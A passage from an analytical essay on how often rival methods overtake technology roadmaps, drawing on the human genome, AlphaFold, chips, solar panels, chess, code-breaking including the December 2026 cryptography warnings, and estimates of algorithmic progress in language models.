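This led to an argument about whether the shotgun method had really worked. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, said that Celera's paper did not test the method or give an independent sequence. The artificial reads were perfectly spaced, each overlapping the next by half its length, so a program could simply reassemble the public sequence. They showed this with one finished chromosome. Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2002), in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, repeated the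 test with all the public data, most of which was still rough, and allowed for errors in the reads. The program produced about two million pieces averaging 1,700 letters. Myers's group concluded that Celera's own paired reads had supplied the long-range order, though they conceded that neither of the company's assemblies was a completely pure test of the method.

Later evidence favours Celera on feasibility. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) compared an assembly that Celera had made from its own shotgun reads with the nearly complete public sequence. The two agreed on the order and orientation of 97% of the sequence, but the public version covered the repeats better. Green was therefore too pessimistic about the method as a whole but right about its weak point. Powledge reports in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that the method had become a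 conventional way to sequence genomes by the end of 2002, and the public mouse project had used it too.

The time saved was probably a year or two. The clone-by-clone method produced a finished human sequence in 2003, two years before the roadmap's target of 2005, and some of that improvement would have happened anyway. Both drafts came out about five years before 2005, but they had many gaps, and the target was a finished sequence.

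### Protein structure

AlphaFold 2 is the best example among the six of a real shortcut. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Researchers had two established ways to find the shape. Most measured it in a laboratory, usually by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which could take months or years per structure. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health began the Protein Structure Initiative to do this in bulk. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars over 15 years and produced several thousand structures.

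Others hoped to calculate the shape by simulating the forces between atoms until the chain folded. In December 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to build a supercomputer, Blue Gene, in about five years, with protein folding as its main scientific goal. IBM built the computers, but simulating folding still took an enormous amount of computation. By 2011 the private laboratory D. E. Shaw Research had simulated the folding of 12 small proteins, using a machine designed for such simulations. The largest had 80 amino acids, while a typical human protein has several hundred.

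Google's AI laboratory DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaFold 2, a neural network that learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had solved and placed in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a compensating change at the other.

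DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, where 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins it scored 87. The best teams had scored around 40 in that category for a decade, until the first version of AlphaFold came close to 60 in 2018. By the middle of 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had solved just under 200,000 structures in half a century.

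Neither roadmap gave a date for solving the structures of most known proteins, so the time AlphaFold 2 saved can't be calculated exactly. A decade or more is a reasonable guess, because the old scores had been almost flat and the simulations still could not handle proteins of ordinary size. AlphaFold 2 did not do everything its rivals were meant to do, because it predicts a protein's likely final shape but not how the protein folds. It is also less reliable for proteins that have no fixed shape. Laboratories still measure structures when the details matter.

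### Computer chips and solar panels

The American semiconductor industry published its first national roadmap in the early 1990s. It set out how small a chip's parts should be in each coming generation, when each generation should arrive and which manufacturing problems the industry had to solve first. Other countries joined in 1998, and the last international edition came out in 2016.

Silicon had rivals with strong backers. IBM spent years on superconducting switches before giving up in 1983. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose gallium arsenide, in which electrons move faster than in silicon, and his company went bankrupt in 1995. Neither technology replaced silicon, and no rival reached the goals of silicon's roadmap sooner.

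The semiconductor roadmap predicted the industry's overall direction much better than the details. Editions from the early 2000s projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but overheating kept them to less than half of that. The industry also planned to print smaller features by switching from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light. It abandoned that step around 2003 because engineers had found that they could keep the 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the chip. This unexpected technique helped the industry keep to the roadmap, which shows that a surprise can rescue the main plan as well as overtake it.

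The roadmap also helped make its predictions come true, since toolmakers and chip companies used it to decide what to have ready by when. A plan that a whole industry coordinates around should be harder to overtake than a forecast nobody acts on.

Many informed people expected a shortcut in solar power, but it didn't arrive. Most solar panels use wafers of crystalline silicon. In 1975 the US government started a programme to bring the price of these panels down to 50 cents per watt by the mid-1980s. *Thin-film* panels looked more promising in the long run. Their makers spread another material directly onto glass, in a layer about a hundredth as thick as a wafer, which avoids growing crystals and sawing them into slices.

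For a while this seemed to be working. The price of purified silicon rose above $400 a kilogram in 2008, and early the next year the thin-film company First Solar announced it was making panels for less than a dollar per watt. Thin film reached about a sixth of the market. The US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to another thin-film company, Solyndra. But high prices had encouraged firms to build new silicon refineries, and within a few years silicon cost around $20 a kilogram. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, Chinese manufacturers greatly expanded production of crystalline panels, and thin film fell to a few percent of the market.

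The crystalline roadmap still missed its date by about 25 years. Its target of 50 cents in 1975 dollars was equal to about two dollars in 2010, which is roughly when silicon panels reached that price. The planned method nevertheless got there first, so missed deadlines on a roadmap are poor evidence that something else will overtake it.

### Chess

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, says that the early programs emphasised imitating how people think about chess. In the late 1970s a program called Chess 4.5 suggested that faster hardware might be more fruitful. Fast search therefore began as a rival to the plan of imitating human thought, and had replaced that plan by the 1980s.

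Progress followed the roadmap from then on. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress from the first complete program in 1951. Former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent years trying to write a program that planned like a master, but never produced a competitive one. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov using 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips.

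Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how well a modern chess program would have played on old computers. He used Stockfish 8, which searches ahead as Deep Blue did but much more selectively. He ran 10,000 matches in which it played older programs and slowed-down copies of itself, then matched its speed at each setting to computers of the past. At 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's rating of about 2,850. A 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run 70 million. On this estimate, better software would have matched the champion on an ordinary desktop three years before Deep Blue did it on a supercomputer. Hippke estimates that the software advantage was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

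In his follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used measurements of how many positions Stockfish could examine per second on old processors. These moved the date to 1997, which he considers closer to reality. The PC programs of the time only reached that level in about 2006. But the new date is also imprecise. In one of his measurements, a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move in his baseline, and Stockfish had a rating of almost 3,000 with that many. He warns that the match between positions and years could be off by a factor of a few. His original test also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which he admits in the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang* was almost unheard of in the days of the 486.

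A shortcut to champion-level chess probably existed in the mid-1990s, but nobody found it. On a desktop, it would have saved at most three years, though at a far lower cost than Deep Blue. On a large computer, the same software might have won in the late 1980s, if its advantage really was worth ten years.

It is less clear that anyone could have developed an engine like Stockfish in 1994. Programmers improve such engines by playing thousands of quick games after each change to see whether it helped, which would have taken a great deal of computer time then. The problem is even worse for Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network. Hippke estimates that it would have a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but somebody would first have to train the network on modern machines. A method that needs little computing power to run can still need a great deal to discover. Evidence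 that a far more efficient method for general AI exists would therefore not by itself show that anyone is likely to find it soon.

### Did the rivals have anything in common?

The rivals that succeeded seem to have used what the roadmap had already produced, and most experts seem to have known about them but not taken them seriously enough. These two patterns might help distinguish rivals that succeed from those that fail.

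| Case | Time saved by a rival | Use of the roadmap's results | Expert opinion of the rival beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | Little or none for most ships | Little | Doubtful, but the Board paid for it |
| Human genome | Probably a year or two | Heavy: public maps and sequence | Established researchers rejected it |
| Protein structure | Perhaps a decade or more | Heavy: the archive of solved structures | Respected, but few expected such accuracy |
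| Computer chips | None | Some: shared manufacturing methods | Serious enough for large investments |
| Solar panels | None | Little | Many expected it to win |
| Chess | None | Little | Popular early on, then out of favour |

The evidence for the first pattern is good in two cases. Weber and Myers planned from the start to use the landmarks that public researchers were placing along the chromosomes. They thought this would greatly simplify assembling the genome, by reducing it to filling in the stretches between neighbouring landmarks. According to Waterston and colleagues, Celera depended mainly on the public maps to fit its pieces onto the chromosomes. AlphaFold 2 relied even more on earlier work, since without the archive it would have had almost nothing to learn from. Longitude doesn't fit the pattern, because Harrison's watch could keep time without any lunar tables.

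If the pattern is real, a shortcut should become more likely as a roadmap advances, because a rival has more to build on. Bostrom similarly expected work on brain emulation to lead first to brain-inspired AI. But the time a shortcut can save depends on how much work is left. The public genome project was only a few years from finishing when Celera appeared, so there was little time to save. When AlphaFold 2 appeared, laboratories still had nearly all protein structures left to measure.

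The second pattern, that the successful rivals were all known beforehand, is much less useful. People had discussed timekeepers for two centuries, Weber and Myers published their plan before Celera existed, and the first AlphaFold won CASP two years before its successor did. Somebody worried about a shortcut should therefore spend some time looking at existing methods that most of the field has dismissed. But the failed rivals were just as well known. Thin-film solar, gallium arsenide and superconducting switches all had able supporters and plenty of money. Experts' dismissal of a rival is weak evidence about whether it will succeed, especially as their reasons may be good. Green's objections to the shotgun method, for example, were detailed and partly correct.

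Outside money doesn't distinguish the winners from the losers either. Perkin-Elmer and Google could fund ideas without persuading the people who ran the existing programmes, and this probably made a difference for the genome. But Harrison won with money mainly from the official body, and thin film lost even though its investors could also ignore silicon engineers.

### Why six cases don't give a base rate

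Three of the six roadmaps had a successful rival because the cases were chosen to give three examples of each outcome, so the split doesn't mean the chance of a shortcut is 50%. A different selection could just as easily have included one successful rival, or five.

Choosing whichever examples come to mind would also give a misleading answer, because people remember surprising successes. For example, *Two books about longitude* complains that Dava Sobel's popular account of Harrison, in which a lone craftsman struggles against hostile astronomers, has become the default version. Royal Museums Greenwich says more generally that historians often spend much more time on heroic inventions than on how they came into everyday use. Hardly anyone writes a popular book about a plan that worked as expected, or about a clever alternative that went nowhere.

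Selective memory can greatly inflate a base rate. Suppose rivals overtake 5 roadmaps in every 100, and people remember all 5 of those but only one in ten of the other 95. They will remember about 15 cases, a third of them successful shortcuts, so the apparent rate will be about seven times the true one.

The record also leaves out shortcuts that people missed. We know about the one in chess only because Hippke ran modern software at old speeds, and there may be many others that nobody has looked for. Missed shortcuts don't belong in a count of how often rivals arrive, but they do suggest that more shortcuts exist than people find, and that searching harder could make rivals arrive more often.

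To get an unbiased sample, researchers would have to choose the roadmaps without knowing how they turned out. They could take every plan of a certain kind that funding agencies, scientific academies and industry bodies published in a given period, if it named a goal, a method and a date. They would then follow each plan for a fixed number of years and record whether anyone reached the goal, by which method and when. Plans that failed with no replacement would have to stay in the sample. Fusion power has missed its early target dates by decades, and each of those years should count as one in which a shortcut could have arrived but didn't.

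The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as a different method. A strict judge might call the shotgun approach only a variation on clone-by-clone sequencing, since both break up DNA and join overlapping reads, while a generous one might count the use of water in chip-making as a shortcut. Two people could classify the cases separately and compare their answers, ideally working from a description of the original plan that didn't reveal the outcome.

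Six roadmaps would also be too few to estimate the rate precisely, even if they were picked at random. If rivals had overtaken three of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A study would need roughly 140 roadmaps to measure a rate of around 10% to within five percentage points. Many of them would be for modest goals, such as a cheaper battery, and it isn't clear how much we could learn from these about a goal as ambitious as general AI. Restricting the sample to ambitious plans would make it more relevant but much smaller.

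Nobody appears to have assembled a sample like this. The studies of jumps by AI Impacts and Sempere started from technologies, most of which had no published plan to overtake. AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* lists a similar project that the group hoped to do, which was to find past technological projects with clear long-term goals and estimate how long it took to achieve them to varying degrees. That would mainly show how late such projects tend to be, but anyone who did it could also record which method succeeded. Factoring large numbers would be one of the easier fields to study, because researchers have published estimates of how long a problem would take and then seen others solve it.

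## What does code-breaking show about unexpected algorithms?

Encryption is a good place to look for shortcuts because its users rely on nobody finding a much faster way to break it. A hospital that encrypts a patient's records today may need them to stay secret for fifty years. Cryptographers also write down their claims with a number of steps and often a date, so others can check them later. Some of these claims already allow for ordinary progress. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) recommended key lengths on the assumption that better methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months.

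### How often do algorithms improve enormously?

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied algorithms in general in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used textbooks and more than a thousand research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family is all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. For each method, they recorded how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. If an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes n, the new one is a thousand times faster on a list of 1,000 items and a million times faster on a list of a million.

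About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved enormously, usually because the first method took exponential time and a later one didn't. With an exponential method, each extra item might double the work, so 100 items would take about 10^30 steps, while a method that takes n³ steps would need only a million. Sherry and Thompson also found that 18% of the families had improved faster than computer hardware for inputs of a thousand items, and 43% had for inputs of a billion.

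The 14% covers the whole history of each family. If we guess that the average family is about fifty years old, the rate is about 0.3% a year, not far from the 0.1% that AI Impacts found for large jumps in technology. The rate may be lower for a problem that people have studied for decades, since Sherry and Thompson found that families improved less often in later decades than in the 1970s.

Their measure can also overstate how good a new method is, because it leaves out constant factors. A method can count as a great improvement even if it beats older methods only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever use. Computer scientists call such methods *galactic*.

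### RSA-129

RSA is a widely used form of *public-key* encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching secret key can read it. The published key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can work out the secret key. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* presented a challenge from RSA's inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who offered $100 for decoding a message protected by a 129-digit number, later known as RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years.

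Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors 17 years later, in April 1994. About 600 volunteers had run the calculation on some 1,600 machines for around eight months.

Much of the error in this story was about algorithms that already existed, though the story is often used to show how wrong experts can be about future ones. The inventors' journal article of February 1978, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, gave a far lower estimate. It included a formula for the work needed by Richard Schroeppel's unpublished method. The table applies that formula to a 129-digit number.

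| | Amount of work | Speed per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate, 1977 (125 digits) | 10^33 multiplications of very long numbers | 1 billion | 40 quadrillion years |
| Formula published in 1978 (129 digits) | 7 × 10^17 operations | 1 million | 23,000 years |
| The actual calculation, 1993–94 (129 digits) | 1.6 × 10^17 machine instructions | 7.5 billion | 8 months |

Better methods, not faster machines, explain the whole gap between the first row and the last. Rivest had already assumed a computer that could multiply two 125-digit numbers in a billionth of a second, which was beyond even the volunteers' 1,600 machines combined. Schroeppel's method, however, had narrowed the gap by a factor of more than 10^15 within months of the column.

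Measured against the 1978 formula, nearly all of the speedup came from machines. The volunteers did about a fifth of the work the formula implied, and did it 7,500 times as fast. This split is rough because an operation in the formula is not the same as a machine instruction, and the formula ignores some smaller factors.

Later methods made more difference to longer numbers. The inventors had recommended using 200 digits, for which the formula gives 1.2 × 10^23 operations. In 2005, a team in Germany factored a 200-digit number with work equal to about 75 years on one 2.2-gigahertz processor, or 5 × 10^18 processor cycles. That was more than 20,000 times less work than the formula gave 27 years earlier, mostly thanks to the number field sieve, a method developed around 1990. The improvement averages about 45% a year, slightly less than the 59% Lenstra and Verheul allowed for. An allowance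 for steady improvement would therefore have covered a new idea that cut the work by a factor of thousands.

### The known route to breaking RSA

The known way to break RSA at the key sizes now in use is with a large quantum computer. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let such a computer factor numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Nobody has yet built one big enough. Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which are so error-prone that builders need hundreds or thousands of physical qubits to make one reliable qubit.

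Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* what a quantum computer would need to break a common key size of about 617 digits. In 2025, Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, assuming the same hardware speed and error rate. The reduction came from better methods for arithmetic and error correction.

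Gidney's machine would be at least twenty times smaller but would run much longer, so the total work is about the same. The first design needs 160 million qubit-hours, and the second could need nearly as many. The smaller size still matters a great deal, because machine size is the main obstacle and a spy agency can easily wait a week. If the largest quantum computers doubled in size every two years, a twentyfold reduction would make a break possible almost nine years sooner.

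Gidney was improving a method that everyone expected to work, so none of this is a shortcut. But it shows that theoretical work on a known method can move an expected date by nearly as much as AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Officials have to allow for such shifts when they set deadlines. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies must move their most important systems to *post-quantum* encryption, which should resist quantum computers, in stages by the end of 2030 and 2031, and the remaining systems by 2035.

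### SIKE

An algorithmic shortcut broke SIKE, one of the candidates for post-quantum encryption. SIKE was a public-key scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, and it grew out of a design that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. Its designers entered it in a contest run by the US standards agency NIST to find replacements for RSA. In early July 2022, after more than four years of public review, NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study.

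Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. Their program broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The designers had meant that version to be at least as hard to break as a standard cipher that takes about 10^38 guesses. An hour on one core is around 10^13 processor cycles, so the designers had overestimated the difficulty by a factor of roughly 10^25.

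Castryck and Decru broke SIKE using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Specialists had spent years checking SIKE without seeing that the theorem applied. There had been some warning, because SIKE revealed extra information that a harder version of the same problem does not reveal, and other researchers had already used such information to attack variants of the scheme.

SIKE was one of many failures. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered several designs himself, counted them in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). By the end of 2023, 33 of the 69 first-round designs had fallen below the contest's minimum level of security, at least in their smallest proposed version. Of the 48 still unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019, 12 were broken in the next five years, or about 6% a year. Many of these attacks were much less dramatic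 than the one on SIKE.

This is close to the unbiased sample that roadmaps lack, because NIST fixed the list before anyone knew which designs would fail. It also reflects poorly on expert selection. Of the 28 designs that NIST chose for the second round, 10 (36%) had failed by the end of 2023, compared with 25% of all designs that hadn't failed by the end of the first round. Attackers probably worked hardest on the favourites, so the comparison may be unfair to NIST, but its approval didn't make a design safe.

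### The warnings of December 2026

Somebody may now have found a shortcut against encryption in everyday use, but nobody has publicly confirmed one. The official account starts with a press release of 2 December, in which the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The agency said this was because leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

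The NSA also issued a joint statement that day with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the three bodies had assessed the discoveries with the companies involved and found no immediate and widespread threat. They didn't identify the affected systems. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for a faster move.

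#### The published result

Two days before those statements, Anthropic had published four papers on *lattices*, which are grids of points in many dimensions. It credited the results to an internal AI model. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices with a repeating algebraic structure. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of these problems.

The best assessment of the algorithm is the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers. It describes the running time as *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the input size but far more slowly than an exponential. On Sherry and Thompson's measure this would be an enormous improvement, but the algorithm currently has no practical use. Against the smallest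 versions of the two standards, it would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations, and even those attacks are far from feasible.

The advantage is so remote partly because the algorithm gains on its rivals as each structured block of the lattice gets larger, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size fixed at 256 and add blocks to become stronger. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the real standards.

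Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic's researchers also published a version of the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Such a check can establish that a theorem is true, but it can't show how far the theorem threatens a real system. The panel's estimate is the main public evidence on that threat. Its members made the estimate with some help from AI models and describe it as initial.

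Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are safe, and has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Such records would be very useful for estimating how often a search for a shortcut succeeds.

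Another surprise is OpenAI's refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a widely used conjecture that every algorithm for a certain basic logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. In a footnote to its assessment, the panel mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation. If the refutation is right, a faster algorithm exists, and many theorists had been relying on there being none. The panel treats the refutation as established but doesn't say who checked it.

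#### The undisclosed discoveries

The discoveries that prompted the government's warning appear to be separate from Anthropic's published work. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal". According to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*, he said this was completely separate from Anthropic's work and told people to treat anything using RSA or elliptic curves as affected. Cloudflare moved its own deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027.

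Prince gave no technical details, and his company sells protection against such threats. *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Cloudflare's share price rose 15% the day after his posts, while Bitcoin, whose owners depend on elliptic-curve signatures, fell by nearly 12%. Investors evidently took the possibility seriously, but they had no more information than anyone else.

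According to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the NSA's technical advice may be a reason to abandon some 256-bit elliptic curves sooner, but he also points out that it doesn't describe RSA as compromised. This is an interpretation of indirect wording, and the agency has not confirmed it. NIST published a short statement on 3 December that doesn't name any algorithms either. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

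The main problem is probably with older systems, because the agencies are telling people to move to the new standards, two of which use lattices. The agencies also describe the threat as additional to quantum computing, which suggests a method for ordinary computers. That method could be anything from a modest reduction in the work needed to break one type of key to a serious break. Some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

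Code-breaking discoveries can stay secret for years. Researchers at IBM knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of analysing ciphers, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it around 1990. Anyone counting shortcuts from public records in the 1980s would have missed it. A careful count should treat the 2026 discoveries as unresolved until somebody publishes them, since leaving them out would amount to assuming that they are minor.

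### How far does this carry over to general AI?

A success in code-breaking is easy to recognise, because anyone can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give the right number. General AI has no equivalent check, because people disagree about which tasks it must do and how well. A new method might look like a shortcut on one set of tests and fail on the next. Few people have also made a precise claim that no method could reach general AI with much less computation, so there are fewer predictions to compare with what happens.

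General AI is also a broader goal than breaking a code, which makes sudden success less likely. Someone building it has to find a method that works across nearly all skilled intellectual work. A code-breaker needs only one weakness, and the one in SIKE came from a feature that its designers could have left out.

Testing an idea is also slower and more expensive in AI than in code-breaking. Castryck and Decru needed one processor and an hour to show that their attack worked. A rival to language models might look unremarkable until somebody paid for a large training run. The need for such a run would give others time to notice the idea, but it might also prevent the idea from getting a fair trial.

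In one respect, encryption makes shortcuts look too rare. Cryptographers choose problems that seem to have no shortcut, and discard the ones that turn out to have one. RSA has survived because in 49 years nobody has published a method for ordinary computers that makes it unsafe at every practical key length. Nobody chose intelligence for its difficulty, and the human brain is at least evidence that an efficient method is physically possible, while there is no such evidence for factoring on an ordinary computer.

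The yearly rates in this record run from about 0.3% for enormous improvements in textbook algorithms to 6% for breaks of new encryption schemes. The language-model roadmap is young, like the new schemes, and people have spent years rather than decades looking for something to overtake it. But many of the breaks counted in the 6% were small, and each required only a single flaw, so the rate for a shortcut to general AI is probably well below 6%.

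## How much of AI's own progress came from a few new ideas?

The history of AI is more direct evidence about algorithmic shortcuts than the history of ciphers or ships. A roadmap for scaling already includes continued improvement in methods at about the usual rate, but we can infer little about shortcuts from that rate alone. If the improvement comes from hundreds of small refinements, it will probably continue fairly smoothly, but if most of it came from one or two large ideas, the next one could arrive at any time, or not for decades.

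### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

To compare two methods, researchers train models of several sizes with each one, then work out how much compute each method needs to reach the same error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison between the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. A transformer can access every earlier word directly, and in training it processes all the words of a passage at once.

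The error is a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. It can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9. Writing C for training compute in FLOP, they fitted these curves:

Transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's curve reaches an error of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor, at about 1.25 × 10^15 FLOP. The LSTM's curve reaches it at about 8.5 × 10^15, so the transformer is 6.8 times as efficient at this level of error. The paper gives 7.9, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the published curves.

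Companies rarely publish experiments like these on their best models, so most estimates of the historical rate come from comparing models that different developers happened to release.

### How fast have methods improved?

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early estimate of algorithmic progress in image recognition. They found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, with one forty-fourth of its training compute. The compute needed had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

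Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with a standard formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They adjusted it so that each parameter and each word of data counted for more each year, then fitted it to hundreds of published models. They estimated that efficiency had risen about threefold a year, or 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. With updated data, the 95% range for the yearly multiple is 1.5 to 64.

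Anson Ho, the lead author, later collected other estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, the research group where he works. In December 2025, Epoch AI published a new estimate of a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 2 to 50 across families of models. Two other analyses of the data gave 10 and 20. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

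The estimates differ partly because the 2024 paper covers only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the two later papers also include some of the gains from the training that follows.

The methods have different weaknesses too. Scher picked levels of ability and tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach them, as Epoch did in one of its analyses. Few models have public compute figures, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold gain if that rate held for a year. Statistical models give steadier results but need assumptions. Ho's model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have inflated the estimated growth rate by as much as a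 factor of nine.

Some of the measured saving also depends on compute that nobody counted. Developers can train a small model to copy a large one, which is called *distillation*. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the original.

Ho's own best guess is that methods across all stages of training become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. He finds the number suspicious because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs aren't very different. He thinks better data and larger scale account for much of the gap.

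### How much came from better data?

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from training on better text. Patel and Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models from scratch on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

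At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text draws on the whole web and uses a trained program to pick out the pages most likely to help.

Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times, so much of the benefit seems to overlap. Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is only about half of Ho's: their models were small, they left out some kinds of improvement, and other tests would have given different rates. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

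If data explains most of the measured rate of progress, new ideas about model design have contributed less than the headline figures suggest. But Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has gone into making very large training runs possible, and a comparison of small models does not measure that contribution.

### Taking the innovations out again

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the large ideas directly. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, then compared newer components with their predecessors. For each one, they measured how much less compute the newer version needed to reach an error of 5.3.

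| Newer component | Compute saved (factor) |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal signals before each processing step instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the parameters, in place of a simpler one | 1.67 |
| "Rotary" encoding of each word's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling the signals | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for how large each adjustment should be | Under 1.05 |

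These refinements are useful, but none looks like a breakthrough. Their combined effect is also smaller than their separate scores suggest. Based on those scores, undoing four changes at once should have removed a 3.55-fold gain, but it removed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Papers that introduced a component also tended to report larger gains than later comparisons found.

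Switching from an LSTM to a fully modern transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Including published estimates for improvements that weren't tested in these experiments, such as better data, brings the total to about 76. That is almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000 in Ho's paper.

The transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with compute. This closes most of the gap at larger scales. The table applies the two formulas above at different scales.

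| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need for the same error |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | About the same |
| 10^15 | 6 times as much |
| 10^17 | 37 times as much |
| 10^19 | 220 times as much |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (a leading model in 2023) | 3,600 times as much |

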